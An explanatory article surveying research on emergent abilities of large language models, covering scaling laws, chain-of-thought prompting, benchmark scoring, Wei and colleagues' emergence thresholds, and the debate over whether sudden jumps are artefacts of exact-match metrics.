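# Emergent abilities of large language models, and whether passing knowledge tests shows sound reasoning

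## What is a language model, and what would sound reasoning by one be?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from an enormous amount of text, to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Nobody built a reasoning component into them, yet they pass exams in law and medicine, solve mathematical problems and set out their solutions step by step. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and some of these abilities fit that definition. Researchers disagree about whether the models reach their answers by reasoning. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) argues that good scores cannot show whether they do, because simple heuristics could also do very well on many of the tests.

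### Next-token prediction, loss and scale

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and a little on words such as "a" or "located". To produce any text, including poems and proofs, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

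The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers it uses in its multiplications and additions. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion of them. A model's parameters start out random. During training, a program runs the model on passages of real text, compares its probabilities with the actual next token, and shifts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable.

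The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is about 0.69 for a token with probability 0.5, 4.6 for one with probability 0.01, and zero for one with probability 1. The average of these penalties is the loss, and lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of about 10.8.

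Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually given in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at about six operations per parameter per token of training text, with two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustments. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives its training data as 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³, operations. Researchers use "scale" to mean a model's training compute, number of parameters or amount of training data, which usually grow together.

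Loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, as long as data and training time did not run short, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a 5% reduction. The exponent for compute is smaller, about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. The loss must also level off above zero, because no model can predict every word a person will choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a floor to the law, L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the compute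 C becomes.

Scaling laws let a developer predict a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones, but not which exam questions that model will answer correctly.

### Prompts, chains of thought and later training

Pre-training is the long first phase of training, on general text. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of a particular task, typically thousands or more. Few-shot prompting skips fine-tuning. The user puts a few solved examples in the input ("dog: chien; bread: pain; cheese:") and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples. They called the effect in-context learning and deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

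Prompts whose examples show only questions and answers often failed on problems with several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to each example, and the models then wrote out their own intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given ordinary examples, but when the examples included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the technique raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Part of the appeal is that once the model has written "3", that 3 is in the text from which it predicts the next token, so it no longer has to get from question to answer in a single step.

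Reasoning models write such chains without being asked, because of how developers train them after pre-training. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes a common sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model on worked solutions, from which it learns the format. Next, they collect human judgements of its responses, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use the predictions as a reward. Then they train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these automatic checks as one reason reinforcement learning, or training by reward, became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

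*DeepSeek-R1*, by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), described an unusually simple version of the method, which trained the model R1-Zero without worked solutions. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, a program scored them, and training made the responses that scored above the group's average more probable. The reward depended on giving a correct final answer and keeping the working between two markers, but not on the quality of the working. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the model's working grew much longer.

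### Benchmarks, chance and credit

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced one of the best known, usually called MMLU, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. To test GPT-3, they ended the prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, so the model wrote no argument for its choice.

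Someone who guesses every answer on such a test scores 25% on average. Scores need to be compared with this chance level to be meaningful. A model that knew the answers to a fifth of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 40%, because about a quarter of its guesses would be correct. Small differences near 25% mean little, particularly within one subject. On 100 questions, the minimum for an MMLU subject, luck alone commonly moves a guesser's score up or down by four points.

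When the model has to write the answer itself, the scoring rule, or metric, needs more thought. Suppose the right answer is 1392 and the model writes 1382. Exact match gives it zero, while a rule with partial credit might give it three quarters for getting three of the four digits right. A model that improves from one correct digit to three still scores zero under exact match.

### Built-in rules and learned ones

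Older artificial intelligence programs had a part whose job was to reason. Expert systems, which spread widely in the 1980s, kept facts and if–then rules in a knowledge base, and a separate component, the inference engine, applied the rules to the facts. For example, given the fact that Moby is a whale and the rules that whales are mammals and that mammals have kidneys, the engine matches the fact to the "if" part of the first rule and adds the fact that Moby is a mammal. It then matches this new fact to the second rule and adds that Moby has kidneys. A theorem prover similarly applies the rules of formal logic. In both cases, an engineer can identify the rule behind every conclusion.

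Most language models are transformers, which have no separate part for reasoning and run the same operations on a syllogism as on a recipe. Kaplan and colleagues list the main operations to count how much computation they require. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention then adds a weighted blend of information from earlier tokens to each token's numbers, and feedforward layers transform the result one token at a time. After many rounds of this, a last step converts the numbers into probabilities for the next token.

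Some reasoning might still happen. Training might have shaped the weights so that these general-purpose operations carry out something like a rule, and there is some evidence that it can. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama3-70B short sequences of arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and had it complete a new one. After two examples, it was right 95% of the time. By copying internal activity from one problem into another and watching how the output changed, they identified three stages of processing. Some attention units represented a token by its role, A or B, regardless of which token it was. Others predicted the role that should come next, and later ones fetched the token that filled that role. This is fairly close to working with variables, though on a very simple task.

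A right answer does not guarantee such a mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a similar task. With varied data, the networks developed representations of the abstract roles. When every token kept a single role throughout training, the networks still scored near the maximum on new questions of the same kind, but Li and Webb found almost no sign of those representations. Associations between particular tokens and roles were enough to answer the questions. Neither the network's design nor its score on questions like those in training could have shown which of these had happened.

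### Valid arguments and sound ones

"Reasoning" is a loose word. In the essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats it as an umbrella term for several abilities. Philosophers commonly distinguish three types of inference.

In deductive reasoning, true premises guarantee the conclusion. Huang and Chang give the example that all mammals have kidneys and all whales are mammals, so all whales have kidneys. Inductive reasoning goes from observed frequencies to a conclusion that is only likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example that 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise probably speaks both. Abductive reasoning infers whatever would best explain the evidence. For example, if Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row,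 but someone has just seen them jogging together, they have presumably made up. Further information can undo this inference, whereas no added premise can undo a valid deduction. Tim and Harry might turn out to be former business partners with money matters to settle, which would give another explanation for the jog.

A deductive argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. A valid argument can still have false premises and a false conclusion, as in this example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. Outside deduction, true premises don't guarantee the conclusion, but reasoning is sound in a looser sense if its premises are true and its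 steps support the conclusion.

An argument can also be invalid even when its premises and conclusion are all true. Consider the argument that all popes live at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. While he was pope, every statement in it was true, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The same reasoning would show that any Swiss Guard who lives there is a pope. Sound deductive arguments always have true conclusions, but bad arguments can have them too, and most benchmarks grade only the conclusion.

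### One exam question, judged three ways

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate their prompts with the high-school question "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23.

*Is the answer right?* The answer is 76, option B. Checking this takes only the letter, and one random guess in four would pass.

*Is the written argument sound?* Suppose the model writes that it takes 75 steps to get from 25 to 100 and that the starting number counts too, which makes 76. That argument is sound. Suppose instead it writes that there are 100 numbers from 1 to 100, that 24 of them lie between 1 and 25 inclusive, and that taking these away leaves 76. The answer is still right, but the argument is unsound, because there are 25 numbers from 1 to 25, and 25 itself should not be taken away. For their chain-of-thought paper, Wei and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen responses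 in which Google's LaMDA had solved a GSM8K problem. In two of them, faulty working had reached the correct answer by coincidence, and in the other 48 the working was correct. For that model and those fairly simple problems, a right answer was therefore good but not conclusive evidence of sound working.

A model can write a sound argument that played no part in producing its answer. MMLU's questions come from free online sources, so a model may have seen this one in training, along with the answer. It could then favour 76 before counting anything and write out the correct count afterwards. Equally, the faulty count above might be how a model actually got to 76. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it does.

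Researchers can partly test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's chain of reasoning at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer had changed. If the answer is as probable before a step as after it, the step did not affect the answer. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward that depended on the final answer. By the end of training, cutting the chain made almost no difference on 18 of them. On the puzzles where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the answer came to depend more on the written steps.

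## What did Wei and colleagues call an emergent ability, and what did they find?

The physicist Philip Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws alone how large collections of particles behave. At each level of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new properties appear". One of his examples is ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. Hydrogen phosphide, which has a similar shape but is twice as heavy, does this at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms obeys the same laws but never turns inside out, so it keeps whichever of two mirror-image forms it started with.

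The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, applied the idea to machine learning. Other researchers had recently used "emergence" for any behaviour that nobody explicitly builds into a system. Steinhardt wanted to use it for qualitative changes that come from varying a quantity, as when ice melts because the temperature rises. In a second essay, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), Steinhardt reserved the term "phase transition" for sharp changes.

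Some abilities seemed to emerge abruptly as language models grew. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that developers could predict a model's loss but not its specific abilities. Every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. Loss is averaged over many kinds of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text, so a model can get much better at them while its loss barely changes.

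### The definition and its curve

Wei and colleagues adapted Steinhardt's definition of emergence, narrowing it to language models. They call an ability emergent when "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

The definition implies that a scaling curve, which plots each model's score against its training compute, stays flat near chance until some critical scale and then rises well above it. Chance is 25% on MMLU and practically zero when a model has to write out the answer to an arithmetic problem. Anyone who had seen only the scores below the critical scale would have expected larger models to stay near chance too.

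However, the points are often far apart. The two largest GPT-3 models have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher family has no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion. A curve through these points shows that scores rose somewhere in the gap, but not how abruptly. For example, a GPT-3 with 50 billion parameters might have added three-digit numbers correctly about half the time.

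Wei and colleagues mostly used compute as their measure of scale, but plotting results against parameter count would usually have given a curve of the same shape. For example, every GPT-3 model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute rose roughly in proportion to parameter count. DeepMind's Chinchilla is an exception. It has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, also from DeepMind, but was trained on about four times as much text, so training them took nearly the same compute. Both score well above chance on MMLU.

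Wei and colleagues gathered most of their evidence from other researchers' experiments. These are some of the thresholds they listed:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Chain of thought on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
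| Following instructions, after fine-tuning | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The highest of these thresholds is nearly 30,000 times the lowest in compute, so there was no single size at which models became capable. A threshold marks where an ability first appears, which can be long before it is reliable. For example, the threshold for three-digit arithmetic comes from a GPT-3 model that got 92% of its additions wrong.

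### Tasks that only larger models could do

The first part of the survey covers few-shot prompting. Many of its tasks come from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 authors at 132 institutions intended to be too hard for the models of the time. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models of 2022 averaged less than 20 on a scale where human experts would score close to 100. GPT-4 later matched or outperformed people on 17 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a harder selection.

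Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by how scores changed with scale, a job two of them did by hand. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks. Another 67 tasks were emergent, 25 of them with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with Google's later PaLM models. No model beat chance on 45 tasks, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were too noisy. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that judging what counted as "near-random" was subjective.

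Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern linking emergence to tasks that need reasoning. Analogical reasoning had one of the highest shares of emergent tasks, as did telling apart the senses of a word and understanding emotions. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out. The share for arithmetic and mathematics was fairly low, which surprised Wei and colleagues because some of the earliest examples of emergence were in arithmetic.

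How researchers set up a test can also affect which group it falls into. Unscrambling words is on the emergent list for BIG-Bench, where the prompt contained two solved examples. Brown and colleagues had given GPT-3 models several kinds of word-scrambling puzzles with 100 solved examples in each prompt, and scores generally rose smoothly with model size.

### Methods that only helped larger models

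The second part of the survey is about techniques. Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it makes no difference, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting is their best-known case. The earlier paper in which Wei and colleagues introduced it gives these scores on the GSM8K word problems:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only (%) | With chain of thought (%) |
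|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The small models wrote out steps when the examples showed them how, but the steps were "fluent but illogical" and led to wrong answers. Larger models made fewer such mistakes. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. Wei and colleagues examined 45 of PaLM 62B's errors and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question and 18 to leaving out a step. PaLM 540B corrected a good share of both kinds.

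Wei and colleagues concluded that chain of thought helps only at around 100 billion parameters, but their own figures suggest that it can help smaller models too. It tripled PaLM 62B's score on GSM8K, and it raised PaLM 8B's score from 55% to 75% on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The model must be able to manage the individual steps, so the size needed depends on how hard those steps are.

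The effect of training models to follow instructions also reversed with size. Google researchers fine-tuned LaMDA on many tasks phrased as instructions, hoping that the resulting model, FLAN, would follow instructions for new tasks. This training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only much larger ones.

### The Word in Context case

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell one sense of a word from another. In each question, the model gets two sentences that share a word, such as "They sat on the bank of the river" and "The bank approved the loan", and has to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. Guessing gets 50%. When Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados introduced the test in *WiC* (2018), the best model they tried scored about 15 points above chance, and people scored about 15 points higher than that model. Those models had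 learned from the test's training examples.

Working only from its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. It scored 48.6% with one solved example. With several, it reached about 55% on the development questions, but this small advantage over guessing disappeared on the official test set.

Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might be responsible. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it has no access to the second sentence while it processes the first. A bidirectional model can use the words before and after each word, which might help with any task that requires comparing two passages. GPT-3's training might also have played a part, since it had learned only to predict the next token, whereas some other models learned to restore damaged text. Brown and colleagues called this "a possible explanation" and thought a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3 would be worth building.

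Later left-to-right models did little better at first. Chinchilla stayed at chance with one example. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model three times the size of GPT-3 scored 51% with one example and 58% with several. A model trained on the task scored 78%.

Then Google tested PaLM, another left-to-right model. The version with 62 billion parameters did not score clearly above chance, but the one with 540 billion did. Both were trained on the same amount of text, 780 billion tokens, so the comparison is a fairly good test of the effect of size. Training the larger version took about eight times as much compute as training GPT-3. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale had been enough to solve the task without a new architecture.

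The result shows that a left-to-right model can do the task from a prompt. It doesn't settle whether a bidirectional model would have succeeded at a smaller size, which was Brown and colleagues' more modest suggestion. The number of parameters can't fully explain the result either, because Megatron-Turing NLG had almost as many as PaLM and still scored close to chance when given one example in the prompt.

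### Why the thresholds moved

A threshold is the size at which one family of models, with its particular training data and design, first scored above chance. Wei and colleagues warned that it is not a fixed property of the ability, because better data or methods could lower it and in some cases already had.

On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including logic-grid puzzles, reading comprehension and understanding metaphors, PaLM 62B beat chance while GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, although PaLM 62B had fewer parameters and used less compute than either. Wei and colleagues thought the reason might be that PaLM's training data contained more program code and more languages, or that PaLM splits numbers into separate digits. Nobody had tested these explanations one at a time, because retraining a large model for each would have cost too much.

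The threshold for following instructions fell even faster. The FLAN experiments had put it at 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human feedback, and people preferred its responses to those of much larger models. The table of thresholds therefore describes the models of 2020 to 2022 and is a poor guide to how large a model has to be today.

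Wei and colleagues acknowledged that scale might never produce some abilities, because some tasks might be too unlike anything in the training data. They also acknowledged that an ability could emerge and then level off before it became useful.

### Improvement that the scores missed

A score can stay flat while a model improves. Suppose the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The loss on that answer halves, from 13.8 to 6.9, but the model will still almost always write something else, so its exact-match score remains practically zero.

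Wei and colleagues checked for this on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, using LaMDA models of different sizes. On all six, the loss improved across the range of sizes where the ordinary score stayed near chance. This weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, since a flat score may only mean that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. However, Wei and colleagues could not use the loss to predict the size at which the score would begin to rise.

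The loss is also harder to interpret for the three multiple-choice tasks among these. Larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, which reduced the average penalty for the wrong options as well as the right one. Some of the improvement therefore came from the models being less overconfident. They began to clearly favour the right option only at about the scale where their accuracy rose.

Wei and colleagues concluded that strict scoring was at best part of the explanation for the jumps. They rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit for an answer close to the right one, and the jumps remained. They also pointed out that many emergent tasks are multiple-choice, so there are no half-right answers for strict scoring to reject. They had thus already considered a version of the argument Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023, that the jumps come entirely from strict scoring.

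### Two tentative explanations

Wei and colleagues said that there were few compelling explanations of why abilities emerge, and offered two ideas for particular kinds of task.

The first concerns depth. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build on the results of the one before. If a problem takes several steps that must be done in order, a model that answers immediately may need a number of layers at least proportional to the number of steps. A model with too few layers would fail no matter how well it had learned each step. Larger models usually have more layers, so they could overcome this limit. Writing out a chain of thought is another way around it.

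The second idea is that a model must store facts in its parameters to answer factual questions without looking anything up, and a small model may have too few parameters to do this. The MMLU results fit this idea to some extent. Between the 7-billion-parameter models and the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics, where recalling facts is less likely to be enough. But Chinchilla passed the threshold with a quarter of Gopher's parameters after training on far more text, so the amount of training text matters as well as the model's size.

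Neither idea explains why a score should stay at chance and then rise sharply. Giving a model more room for facts ought to raise its score gradually.

### What the definition leaves open

The definition does not specify how a model does a task. The emergent BIG-Bench tasks include logical deduction, but also knowledge of Hindu mythology and matching Swahili proverbs to English ones. A model might manage those last two largely from memory. No model beat chance on a task that involved spotting invalid syllogisms. An ability can also be impressive without being emergent. GPT-3 set a record on the trivia test TriviaQA, but scores on that test had risen smoothly with scale.

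The definition also departs from Anderson's idea. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) calls a property emergent if the whole system has it and the individual parts do not, as water is wet but a single water molecule is not. Wei and colleagues instead compare a large model with a smaller one, and both are whole systems. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether sudden change or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

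Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that evidence of emergence should come from inside the model rather than from an abrupt performance curve. They want researchers to find a compact mechanism that accounts for the ability, and to show that interfering with this mechanism changes the model's behaviour. The symbolic mechanisms that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B are an example. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have yet to test most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued in this way.

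When GPT-3 got 80% of its three-digit additions right, Brown and colleagues checked whether it had memorised the answers. They searched its training data for 2,000 of the additions in their test and found only 17. They also noticed that its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake more typical of working out a sum than of recalling it. This evidence is limited, since the search covered only two ways of writing a sum. But it helps to show whether GPT-3 had learned to add or had memorised the sums, which can't be inferred from the jump in accuracy from 8% to 80%.

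## Are the sudden jumps real, or produced by the way ability is scored?

A model's score can jump even when its outputs improve gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this probably explains the emergent abilities reported up to then. Researchers had claimed that these abilities appeared suddenly and at model sizes nobody could have predicted, but Schaeffer and colleagues attributed both impressions to the way researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergence as contested in October 2026.

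### How exact match makes steady progress look sudden

The argument starts from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. A loss of ℓ on a token means the model gave that token a probability p = e^−ℓ, so p rises smoothly as the loss falls.

Suppose a correct answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires every token to be right, so the model's expected score is p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). The table shows both for a five-token answer, and its last column shows the exact-match score for a 20-token answer.

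| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

Going from the first row to the second removes 1.5 errors from a five-token answer and adds 30 points to the exact-match score. The next step removes half as many errors and adds 44 points. The distortion is much worse with 20-token answers. The first step then removes six errors per answer but raises the score only from almost zero to 1%. Anyone who had tested just those two models would probably conclude that neither could do the task.

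The formula p^L assumes that the tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. For example, one forgotten carry can spoil several digits. If a model always got either all five digits right or all five wrong, a p of 0.8 would give an exact-match score of 80% instead of 33%, and the distortion would disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues use the formula as an approximation and say that its curves look like the published ones. The expected number of errors is L(1 − p) whether or not the tokens are independent.

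Small test sets can hide progress too. A model with a 0.3 probability of getting each token right would get a five-token answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it would most likely score zero, the same as a model with no ability. Researchers also tend to have few large models to test, so they may miss the sizes at which the score is between low and high.

Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.2 and one of the wrong options 0.4, it gets no credit. It still gets none if these change to 0.35 and 0.36, but after one more small improvement it gets full marks. The Brier score is a smoother alternative. It adds up the squared differences between each option's probability and its correct value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability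 of 0.25 scores 0.75. A model's probabilities can be partly right even though, as Wei and colleagues had pointed out, a multiple-choice question has no half-right answers for strict scoring to reject.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They asked four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs in two ways. When they scored by exact match, performance jumped on answers of four or five digits. When they used token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also tested the models on many more questions and found that every model got more answers exactly right than chance would give. Accuracy fell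 as answers got longer, roughly in line with p^L.

The second test used published BIG-Bench results. If the models change suddenly, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues gave each combination of task, metric and model family an emergence score, which divides the difference between the highest and lowest results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. Most of the cases in Wei and colleagues' hand-compiled list used exact match or multiple-choice grading. LaMDA's outputs were available, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore its multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

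In their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. As they made autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it) larger, the average error fell smoothly. But when they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. They got a similar result with transformers that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a sequence correctly.

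The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not whether one did so in any particular language task. The arithmetic result is stronger evidence, because the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. Schaeffer and colleagues added that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would probably show a jump by chance. They said explicitly that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that the analysis likely produced the reported ones.

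### Objections from Wei and from Berti and colleagues

Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 survey of emergent abilities, replied in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under a softer metric but denied that this makes emergence unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23, he argued, wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful to that person, and any rule for how much credit it deserves would be arbitrary.

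Wei thought a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's exact-match score, but as of 2023 had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

Wei also gave examples of sudden changes that remain under smoother metrics. In one BIG-Bench task, the model has to write English in the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss on this task bends sharply at one point instead of falling evenly as models get larger. On some other tasks, models get worse over several sizes before they suddenly improve. Wei thought any choice of metric was unlikely to make those curves predictable.

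Another objection to emergence is that testing models at enough intermediate sizes would show a continuous curve. Nobody expects one extra parameter to take a model from guessing to scoring 90%. Wei conceded that the curve might be continuous in this sense. But if scores stay flat up to some size and then rise, the rise can't be predicted from the flat part, and the original definition of emergence was about that unpredictability.

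Berti and colleagues criticise the details of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests. They point out that if a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, its edit distance from the correct answer, 9724, is only one token, but it is wrong by 7,000. This is a good reason not to grade arithmetic by edit distance. It is a weaker objection to the argument about emergence, which requires only a measure of whether the outputs were changing before the exact-match score rose.

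Their complaint about the larger test sets is more serious. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on those tests on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much space as one from 10% to 100%. The curves look smooth, but on the longer answers accuracy still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% between the last few models. The extra questions therefore showed that the small models scored above zero, but did not remove most of the sudden rise.

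Berti and colleagues also think the BIG-Bench analysis set its threshold too high. The analysis counted a combination as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, most people would call that a jump, but the emergence score would be only 8.5, which is the range of 85 points divided by the median step of 10.

### A threshold in the loss

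Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found two exams on which even a smooth metric showed no progress below the threshold. This suggests that strict scoring is not the whole explanation for the jumps.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. It tested each model on 12 benchmarks repeatedly during training, and plotted the scores against the model's loss on its training text at that moment rather than against its size. Points from all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored about the same when their losses were equal.

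On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and in Chinese. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on these four.

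They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but only towards 0.75, which a model can get by giving all four options the same probability. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right ones. Part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA might have the same cause.

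Du and colleagues proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. The older definition, based on model size, is a special case. If the amount of training text is fixed and the loss for a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, the loss falls below a threshold η once N exceeds the critical size, N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α). With more training text, a smaller model can reach the same loss, which would explain why Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU.

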